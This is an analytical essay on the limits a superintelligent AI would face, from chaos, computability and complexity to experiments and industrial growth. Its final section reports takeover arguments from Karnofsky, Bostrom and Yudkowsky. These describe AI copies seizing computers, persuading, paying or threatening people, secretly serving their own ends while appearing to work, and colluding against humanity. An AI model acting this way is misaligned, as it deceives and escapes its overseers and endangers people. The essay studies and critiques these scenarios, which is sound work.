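Weather is the best-known chaotic system, and the usual estimate is that detailed forecasts can never extend much beyond two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

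The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors grow much faster than large-scale ones, so each improvement in measurement extends a weather forecast by less than the last. If errors always doubled every five days, each tenfold improvement would add about 17 days, with no limit on the total. But if the first tenfold improvement added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, halving each time, all possible improvements together would add only ten days. In later simulations, the limit on forecasts was around 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

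Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the originals, and every one improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33 days.

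However, Vonich and Hakim could make these adjustments only because they already knew what the weather had done. Their results suggest that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month from the right starting conditions, but a forecaster would have to identify those conditions in advance. The version of GraphCast they used also divides the world into squares about 100 km wide, which are too large to show the small disturbances that Lorenz thought most important.

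The adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and made small changes to GraphCast's weights instead, and the forecasts improved by about as much. So we can't tell from a close match with past weather whether the measurements or the model had been wrong.

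In another test, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements then shrank from 64% to 10%, so this method may be better at finding real errors in the measurements, though it still relies on hindsight. The two-week limit is less certain than it used to be. A very capable AI might eventually forecast large weather patterns a month ahead, but these experiments give no evidence that it could forecast next year's storms.

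### Questions with no general method

Logic sets limits that would apply even in a world without chaos. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, which is known as the halting problem.

Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether any program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts that the program would stop and stopping if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts D will do. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program H can exist.

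The proof covers every AI that runs on a computer, but it rules out only a method that works for all programs. An AI might still get the right answer in nearly every case that anyone cares about. If a computer has a fixed amount of memory, there is even a general method, which is to run the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. But this can take too long to be practical, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

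Kurt Gödel found a related limit on mathematical proof in 1931. His incompleteness theorem shows that if a set of axioms is free of contradictions, covers ordinary arithmetic, and is simple enough for a computer to list, then some true statements about whole numbers do not follow from it. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves others that cannot be proved. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help, so it would miss any improvement whose benefit it could not prove.

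Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that any particular famous problem is unsolvable. The Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, had been unproven since 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude's help. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that work on the Lean proof checker certified the 17-million-line proof a day later. An AI could solve many more problems like this without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

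People probably face the same logical limits, because most researchers think a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. Genewein and colleagues mention one dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Laplace described his intelligence as if it were looking at the universe from outside. A real AI would be part of the universe it was trying to predict, and in 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved that this alone makes complete prediction impossible. His proof covers any device inside the universe that answers yes-or-no questions about it, whatever the laws of physics are and however much computing power the device has.

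No such device can answer every question correctly. For example, it cannot correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it did not answer no. If it answers no, it is also wrong because it did answer no, so the correct answer was yes.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both be all-knowing if each can be asked any question, whatever the other is asked. Suppose someone asks device A whether B will answer yes, and asks B whether A will answer no. A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they are different, so at least one device is wrong.

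This rules out omniscience, but the questions in the proof are very unusual. A single device might still answer every question about the weather or the outcome of a war, if its answers didn't affect the outcome. It might even predict everything every other device would do.

Predictions about people often affect what happens. If a trusted AI announced on Monday that a bank would fail on Friday, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail on Tuesday. The AI could avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, or it could look for one that would still be true after everyone had heard it.

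### Too many possibilities to check

Some problems have answers that a machine could find in principle, but not in any useful time. Suppose a plan involves n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best plan is to check all 2^n combinations. A million is about 2^20, so a machine that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

| Yes-or-no choices | Time at 10^18 checks a second | Time on a machine a million times faster |
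|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 seconds | About a millionth of a second |
| 80 | 14 days | 1.2 seconds |
| 100 | 40,000 years | 15 days |
| 120 | 42 billion years | 42,000 years |

Even Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer, which runs at the maximum speed physics seems to allow, could check every combination of only about 193 yes-or-no choices in a year.

An intelligent machine would look for a shortcut, and nobody knows how good the shortcuts can get. Computer scientists often study this question with a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, the task is to find out whether any combination of values satisfies them all. Finding such a combination may be very hard, even though it is easy to check whether a proposed one works.

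The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A quick method for 3-SAT would lead to quick methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling, engineering and code-breaking. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has published an accepted proof. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report unconfirmed rumours that AI companies are withholding dangerous discoveries.

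### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI may already have disproved a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. If it is true, adding some fixed number of variables doubles the time, however large the problem already is.

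On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. The models' methods solve 3-SAT in a time of

2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

where c is a constant. When n is extremely large, the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which contradicts the hypothesis. The time is still far too long to count as quick, so P versus NP remains open.

The Lean proof checker has verified a version of OpenAI's proof. That version establishes a slightly weaker result that would still refute the hypothesis, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. The reviewers had not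 announced a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

Many specialists have already accepted the result. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends it from 3-SAT to a very broad class of computations that involve searching for an answer. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still describes the refutations as claims, and lists several problems about networks that the new methods are not known to speed up.

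Even if the refutations are correct, they barely change the practical limit. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type would beat existing ones on general 3-SAT problems only once there were about 2^6000 variables, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990. The conjecture allows methods slightly faster than exponential but rules out any that would cut the exponent from n to, for example, n^0.99. The paper shows that many earlier results about which problems are hard still hold under this conjecture, with only tiny changes.

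AI has also produced evidence that some calculations are inherently hard. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The better-known determinant, ad − bc, looks very similar and has an efficient shortcut for large grids. Claude concludes that the permanent has no efficient shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the proof passed automated checks but that no human mathematician had checked it.

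### When an approximate answer is enough

Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits often concern the worst cases, and that approximate methods can do well with far less compute. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities may take a very long time. But a quick method from the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and programs usually get much closer. Protein folding is also very hard in the worst case, at least in simplified mathematical models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well.

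Some problems are hard even to approximate. In 3-SAT, if every condition involves three different variables, choosing values at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 2001 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing even slightly more than seven-eighths whenever all the conditions can be satisfied would be as hard as solving 3-SAT itself.

Approximation is also useless against good encryption, because a key that is almost right won't decrypt the message. A 256-bit key has too many possible values for any computer to try them all. If the encryption has no hidden weakness, a superintelligence could not break it by guessing, although it might steal the key or trick someone into revealing it.

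### Even an ideal mind has to look

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has unlimited computing power, so it is a good test of whether reasoning alone could make a mind all-knowing.

AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The Legg-Hutter measure gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

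No computer can calculate this score exactly, because of the halting problem. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running every shorter program to see what it does. Some run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify which ones. AIXI has the same difficulty, because it treats every program as a possible description of the world.

AIXI needs very little evidence. Suppose the world follows fixed rules that fit into a 1,000-bit program, about as much information as 125 letters of text, and AIXI has to predict a sequence of yes-or-no observations. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, eliminates those that contradict the observations, and predicts the outcome with more of the remaining weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−1000 and is never eliminated, so AIXI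 can make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

But AIXI still has to make the observations. If someone picks a 40-bit password by tossing a coin 40 times, there are about a trillion equally likely possibilities, and AIXI's first guess is no more likely to be right than a child's. Knowing all the laws of physics would not help unless AIXI also knew how the coin landed each time.

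AIXI also has trouble with worlds that contain AIXI. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI, so none of its hypotheses includes itself or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this. They also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for AI that has to be useful in the real world.

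### Above humans but within the limits

Genewein and colleagues group the limits on a superintelligence under six headings. The table's last column adds something each limit leaves possible.

| Type of limit | What no AI could do | What an AI might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Send information faster than light, or store an unlimited amount in a finite space | Think thousands of times as fast as a person |
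| Real time | Skip experiments that it cannot simulate accurately | Run many experiments at once |
| Physical manipulation | Build every imaginable arrangement of matter, or build anything instantly | Design better tools and factories |
| Ignorance | Measure or control everything exactly | Use more sensors and learn more from each reading |
| Complexity | Solve every hard problem exactly in a useful time, if the usual conjectures are true | Find better approximations |
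| Logic | Decide whether every program stops, or prove every truth | Prove theorems that have defeated people for centuries |

All these limits apply to people too. People may already be fairly close to them in a few areas, such as predicting a pinball's path, but there is no sign that they are close in mathematics, engineering or most of science.

The 30 million AI researchers in Davidson and Houlden's example would each be better than any human expert and 120 times as fast. They would not violate any of the limits in the table, but they still could not predict where the pinball would be after 20 bounces.

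A mind can win a contest without predicting everything, because a small advantage over its opponent may be enough. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the invasion of Normandy went ahead. German commanders had expected the weather to prevent a landing, and some were away from their posts. The chess program Stockfish can't calculate every line to the end of the game, but it beats the world's best players.

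## How far can thought alone change the physical world?

The forecast for Normandy was valuable because the Allies had thousands of ships ready to sail. A superhuman AI would also need equipment, materials and time to use what it knew, and often experiments to find out what works. How far it fell short of omnipotence would depend partly on how much science and engineering it could do just by thinking.

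### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

In "Thinkism", a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every scientific paper ever published, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Researchers have to get it from experiments, which can't run faster than cells and bodies react. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the processes they model, but someone still has to check them against those processes.

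Kelly was responding to a scenario in which an AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later. He expects "not much" to happen on the day after a superhuman AI appears. But he agrees that such an AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. He has a strong argument against instant transformation, but we can't use it to judge whether a century of medical progress would take five years or eighty.

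### Yudkowsky's message from the stars

Yudkowsky argued nearly the opposite in a short story the same year. In the story, people on a world where the average IQ is 140 see stars brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The first part of the message ends after seven weeks and about 4.2 million bits, and the next arrives ten years later. Scientists work out that each part is a picture of another universe, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

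The people in the story eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation and that the senders are slow and not very bright. They get onto the senders' internet, order proteins from laboratories there, and use them to build machines in the outer world. The whole operation takes three of the senders' days. The people represent an AI, and the senders represent humanity.

The story illustrates how much evidence people waste. Each bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by likelihood, so 40 bits could in principle pick out one possibility from a trillion. Yudkowsky thinks humans learn far less than this from what they see. He claims a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

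A superintelligence that saw three webcam frames of a falling apple might think of general relativity, as Yudkowsky says, but it couldn't tell from those frames whether the theory was right. Three frames are enough to measure acceleration. If they are a thirtieth of a second apart, the apple falls about 1.1 cm further in the second interval than in the first. But near the Earth's surface, Einstein's prediction differs from Newton's by only about one part in a billion. That would change the apple's position by less than a tenth of the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect.

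The story's heroes also think about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, since half a billion years pass for them during the senders' three days. Yudkowsky and Soares later estimated that computer hardware might allow thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person's. At that speed, an AI would get 82 years of thought in three days, about as long as the story's scientists spend on the first eight or nine pictures. The story also depends on proteins designed in a simulation working the first time someone mixes them.

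### Amodei's returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei, takes a position between these two. It imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei then asks what extra intelligence would add. A project may gain little from it if something else is missing, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit the gain.

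| Obstacle | Example | How an AI might reduce it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments can take months | Develop tests on cells that replace them |
| Missing data | Physicists have too few collider results to choose between their theories | Help build a bigger collider sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems defeat long predictions | Predict only slightly further ahead |
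| Human constraints | Trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits | Help improve the trial system |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | No way round it |

He expects these obstacles to limit intelligence severely at first, then less as the AI finds ways around them. In biology, he guesses such an AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

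This guess depends on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise it could be used this way. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery, and that an AI could find such tools at least ten times as fast.

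Amodei is open to the idea that AI could make 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he very much doubts that it could make 100 years of progress in one. These views are compatible. Suppose a century of biology includes a chain of ten six-month experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. The chain takes five years however intelligent the researchers are. But they can run thousands of other chains at the same time, so five years could produce far more than a century's worth of results.

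Amodei calls his forecast a guess, and he runs a company that sells AI. The history of CRISPR shows that people can overlook a discovery for decades, but it doesn't show how many similar discoveries are left. If the remaining ones are harder to find, a tenfold increase in talent might not bring a tenfold increase in discoveries. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader had the opposite worry and doubted that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of the obstacles.

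### The experiments behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best example of computation replacing experiment. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold usually predicts it within minutes or hours. Google DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Amodei calls AlphaFold's success a proof of principle for AI in biology, though AlphaFold is a narrow tool.

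However, AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that experimenters had been collecting in a public database since 1971. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species, so it benefits from evolution's long trial and error. AlphaFold predicted more than a thousand new shapes for every one that people had measured, but it needed those measurements first. There is no similar database of how thousands of different drugs affect people over twenty years of ageing, and collecting the data would take twenty years.

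### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

An AI doesn't need to work out the laws of physics from a falling apple, because it can look them up. The computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argues that using those laws is the hard part. Schrödinger's equation describes how the electrons in a material behave, but every electron affects all the others, so an exact calculation has to include every combination of their positions. For 28 electrons, as in a simple model of salt, dividing space into just ten points in each direction gives

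10^(3 × 28) = 10^84 combinations

This is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so physicists use approximations. The more accurate ones generally take more computation. Titotal gives a simplified comparison of two methods, LDA and GW, on a computer with 128 processor cores.

| Electrons | Time with LDA | Time with GW, usually more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
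| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These times grow quickly, but much more slowly than exponentially. A computer a million times faster could finish the 19,000-year calculation in a week.

Accuracy may be a bigger problem. One standard test is predicting the band gap, which determines the colour of an LED. LDA often gives less than half the true value. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, even the full GW method was wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A superintelligence might find a much better approximation, but titotal sees no reason to assume that a fast and accurate one exists for every problem.

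The engineer Eric Drexler proposed microscopic factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could get such factories started by ordering proteins from ordinary laboratories. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal reviews the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of human researchers who set out in the early 2000s to build such a factory. The group hoped to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, it published only theoretical or computational work, although it also had much less money than it wanted.

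An AI that skipped experiments would have to predict how its proteins would interact, whether the crude machine they formed would work, and whether that machine could build a better one. If a plan has five such steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five work the first time is 33%. Experiments would let the AI correct its mistakes, but the plan might then take months or years.

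Titotal's readers had some good replies. Living cells already copy themselves, so microscopic machines that do this are possible. One reader suggested that engineers could redesign cells to use materials evolution never used. Another thought an AI might discover a better approximation by training on simulations. A third pointed out that an AI could wait weeks for a supercomputer to finish its calculations.

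Improving on cells might still be difficult. *Grey goo is unlikely* explains that a microscopic machine could not keep one part much hotter than another, so it could not melt its building material as most 3D printers do. It adds that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine made of something rare would be limited in the same way. The evidence counts heavily against nanotechnology within days of the first superhuman AI, but much less against nanotechnology after years of AI-run experiments.

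### Which parts of a drug trial could shrink?

Medicine shows more clearly which delays intelligence could remove. The table gives typical figures for a new drug.

| Stage | Typical length | Purpose | What an AI might shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Several years | Find a drug and test it on cells and animals | Most of the search and some of the tests |
| Phase 1 | Several months | Find a safe dose in 20 to 100 people | Planning and analysis |
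| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients | The number of failures, by choosing better drugs |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | Confirm that it works in 300 to 3,000 patients | Recruitment, and the number of patients needed |
| Approval | 6 to 10 months | Let regulators check the evidence | Much of the paperwork |

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb is that a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while a strong one with an effect of 0.5 needs only 64. An AI that designed more effective drugs could therefore test them much faster, even if the rules for trials stayed the same.

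Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case. If a harm takes five years to appear, researchers must wait that long to observe it unless they find an earlier warning sign. Amodei thinks drugs against ageing will depend on finding such signs, because each result would otherwise take decades.

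Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took far less time to design than to test and authorise. Moderna settled the design within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic code in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Infinitely fast thinking would have saved about two days of design, although it might have saved years of the earlier research that made such a quick design possible. Amodei thinks approval could have taken two months instead of nine. He expects a very effective drug to need about a year in total, so a few successive attempts would fit into his 5 to 10 years.

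### The disputed enzyme discovery

A more recent case tests how much an AI can get out of existing data. Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

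According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Together the agents worked for almost 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person, so their speed seems to have come mainly from how many of them there were.

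The next part of the work is slower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists perform all of its laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Amodei suspects it could be a new way to edit genes, but Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist quoted by Scripps News, called the results preliminary and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called them "genuinely intriguing".

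There is also a dispute over who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same thing. His team had studied these enzymes for four years, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its work with Claude. If the agents somehow drew on that work, the case is poor evidence that AI can make such discoveries without help. Otherwise, they matched in a day of searching part of what a human team had found over several years. Either way, the agents found a promising question in data that people had already collected, and only experiments are likely to answer it.

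### How fast could machines build an industry?

Many large projects need factories as well as experiments. If robots could build everything needed to make more robots, their number could grow exponentially. Davidson and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this growth would begin at about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s, because new chip factories take years to build. It could eventually speed up to doubling times of months or less.

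Davidson and colleagues use fruit flies to estimate an upper limit on how fast a robot economy could grow. A fly grows from egg to adult in about seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days, doubling about every 1.2 days. Each new fly has a brain, so biology can double a stock of small computers this quickly. Davidson and colleagues concede that a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone wants, and that flexible chips might take longer to make. Flies also need food that something else has to grow. The example is better evidence that rapid copying is physically possible than that a robot economy would achieve it.

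Exponential growth in energy use would soon reach the limits of the Earth. Sunlight delivers about 170,000 terawatts to the planet, and people use about 20. Energy use would equal all of that sunlight after 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year or 13 months at one a month. Collecting the Sun's entire output in space would allow about 31 more doublings.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light makes exponential growth impossible to sustain. The nearest star is about four light years away, so a signal takes more than eight years to get there and back. The volume of space an expanding civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the 100th and 200th years of expansion, this volume would increase eightfold, which is only three doublings in a century. A superintelligence could become extraordinarily powerful within these limits, but its power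 would not keep doubling every year.

### Slow, impossible and too late

Some goals can't be reached from a given position, however skilled the player is. In chess, a perfect player with only a king left will lose to anyone who knows how to checkmate with a king and queen. The checkmate takes at most ten moves, and foreseeing every possible sequence of moves doesn't help, because none leads to safety.

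A perfect chess player who starts a full game without a queen can lose to a strong, careful human. But chess programs trained to play without a queen can beat good amateurs in fast games, because people make mistakes. Great intelligence can therefore rescue some losing positions against a fallible opponent. A physical problem offers no such mistakes to exploit, so an AI would need enough equipment and time to solve it.

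Most of the obstacles that Kelly, Amodei and titotal describe would slow a project without making it impossible, but a delay can make a project fail if it has a deadline. For example, if an asteroid were heading for the centre of the Earth, someone would have to shift its path by about 6,400 km, the radius of the planet, to make it miss. Ignoring gravity, that would require changing its speed by about 2 cm per second with ten years' warning, or by more than 10 metres per second with a week's warning.

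In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres wide and changed its speed by about 2.7 mm per second. Making an asteroid of that size miss Earth would take about eight such impacts if they happened ten years before the expected collision, but almost 4,000 if they happened a week before. If only a week remained, an AI that needed a month to build its first spacecraft would be too late, even if it had worked out the perfect plan in a second.

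## Would an AI need to be godlike to be catastrophic?

An AI that tried to overpower humanity would have to beat people, not the laws of physics, and people have limits of their own. The smallpox virus, which has no intelligence, killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The harm an AI could do therefore depends on the defences against it as well as its own ability.

AI could also contribute to a disaster without trying to take power. *Keep The Future Human* warns that general AI could help terrorists and hostile governments cause harm with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An AI would need only a good specialist's knowledge to give this help, because its users would supply the motive. It is harder to say whether AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by themselves.

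### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that they could. He sets aside whether AIs would ever want to, and asks only whether they would win if they tried. His argument has five main premises:

1. An AI can do almost any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
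2. Running an AI costs far less than training it, so its developer can run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies can earn money and make their software more efficient, which allows still more copies.
4. Some copies can get control of computers that people cannot easily shut down.
5. The copies work together against humanity.

If all five premises are true, humanity faces an opponent with similar skills and perhaps similar numbers and resources. Karnofsky compares the opponent to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

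His estimate of the number of copies comes from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. After training the first human-level AI, the same computers could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

A more recent estimate gives a similar amount of labour. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that computing clusters in about 2027 will be able to run the millions of fast copies he described in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people. But if each copy needed a hundred times as much compute to think well, the same computers could run only a hundredth as many.

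Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the AIs by switching off computers, because the AIs could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting computers for them, or secretly work for themselves while appearing to do their jobs. He expects companies to have put AIs to work throughout the economy by then, possibly including robots and weapons. He describes these scenarios as speculative, and each depends on the AIs avoiding detection for long enough. He expects warning signs, but notes that revolutions have them too and can still break out very quickly.

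The premise about cooperation is the most doubtful. If many companies and governments have AIs, those AIs might keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power wouldn't protect people if the AIs sided with each other. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a reason they might. If a few companies each run a million copies of a few models, he says, only about ten minds are really making the decisions.

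Copies of one model might well cooperate more easily than millions of strangers would, but two copies working for competing companies could still have opposing goals. Identical copies also share weaknesses, as copies of KataGo do, so a method that exposed one disloyal copy might expose the others too.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world. The lead is relative to everyone else, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed level of intelligence. A fairly modest AI might have such an advantage over people who had already given it control of their weapons, while a superintelligence might lack one if it had an equally capable rival.

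Even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. Its advantage may have been too small, or it may not have wanted to use it that way.

AI could also disempower people without conquering them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three outcomes. AIs could dominate people by controlling them illegitimately, deprive them of what they need to live well, or leave them with no influence over the future of civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical outcomes require extremely powerful AI, but that less powerful AI could cause milder ones.

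He also shows that more capable AI would not always have more reason to dominate people. An AI might want to control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering with it. A much more capable AI might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. But it could still be very dangerous if its goals had no natural stopping point, because it might take the land, energy and materials that people need to survive.

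### Winning by unforeseen means

Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, probably by means nobody could foresee. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had already argued that a sufficiently powerful mind would need only a moderately good connection to the outside world, such as internet access, to gain overwhelming power.

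An amateur who plays chess against Stockfish cannot guess most of its moves, but can be almost certain of losing. Someone could likewise predict the result of a conflict with an AI without predicting the AI's method. So critics who show that one particular plan would fail, such as building nanotechnology from mail-order proteins, have not shown that every plan would fail.

This is a good reason not to trust a defence just because nobody has thought of a way around it. But it doesn't show that a superintelligence would always have a winning plan. We can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur because both sides start with equal pieces and similar programs have won many games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with a civilisation, and the two would not start with equal resources. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about a superintelligence that already controls factories and laboratories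 but wrong about one that has just started running on someone else's computers.

### Would AI be much better at long-term plans?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), object that a hostile AI would be competing with people who have AI tools of their own. They distinguish short-term AI, which does work that people can judge on its own merits, from long-term AI, which pursues a strategy over years. Designing a bridge is short-term work because engineers can test the design before anyone builds the bridge. Taking over the world would be a long-term goal.

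They mainly argue that the future gets harder to predict the further ahead anyone looks, so extra intelligence helps less with longer plans. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They doubt the second would have much of an advantage. For the same reason, they doubt that an AI with long-term goals could easily defeat people who had good AI for short-term tasks.

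As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above, despite earning three times as much. This suggests that long-term leadership doesn't depend mainly on the kind of intelligence these tests measure. But it is weak evidence about superhuman AI, because both groups are well within the normal human range and companies also choose leaders for their experience and social skills.

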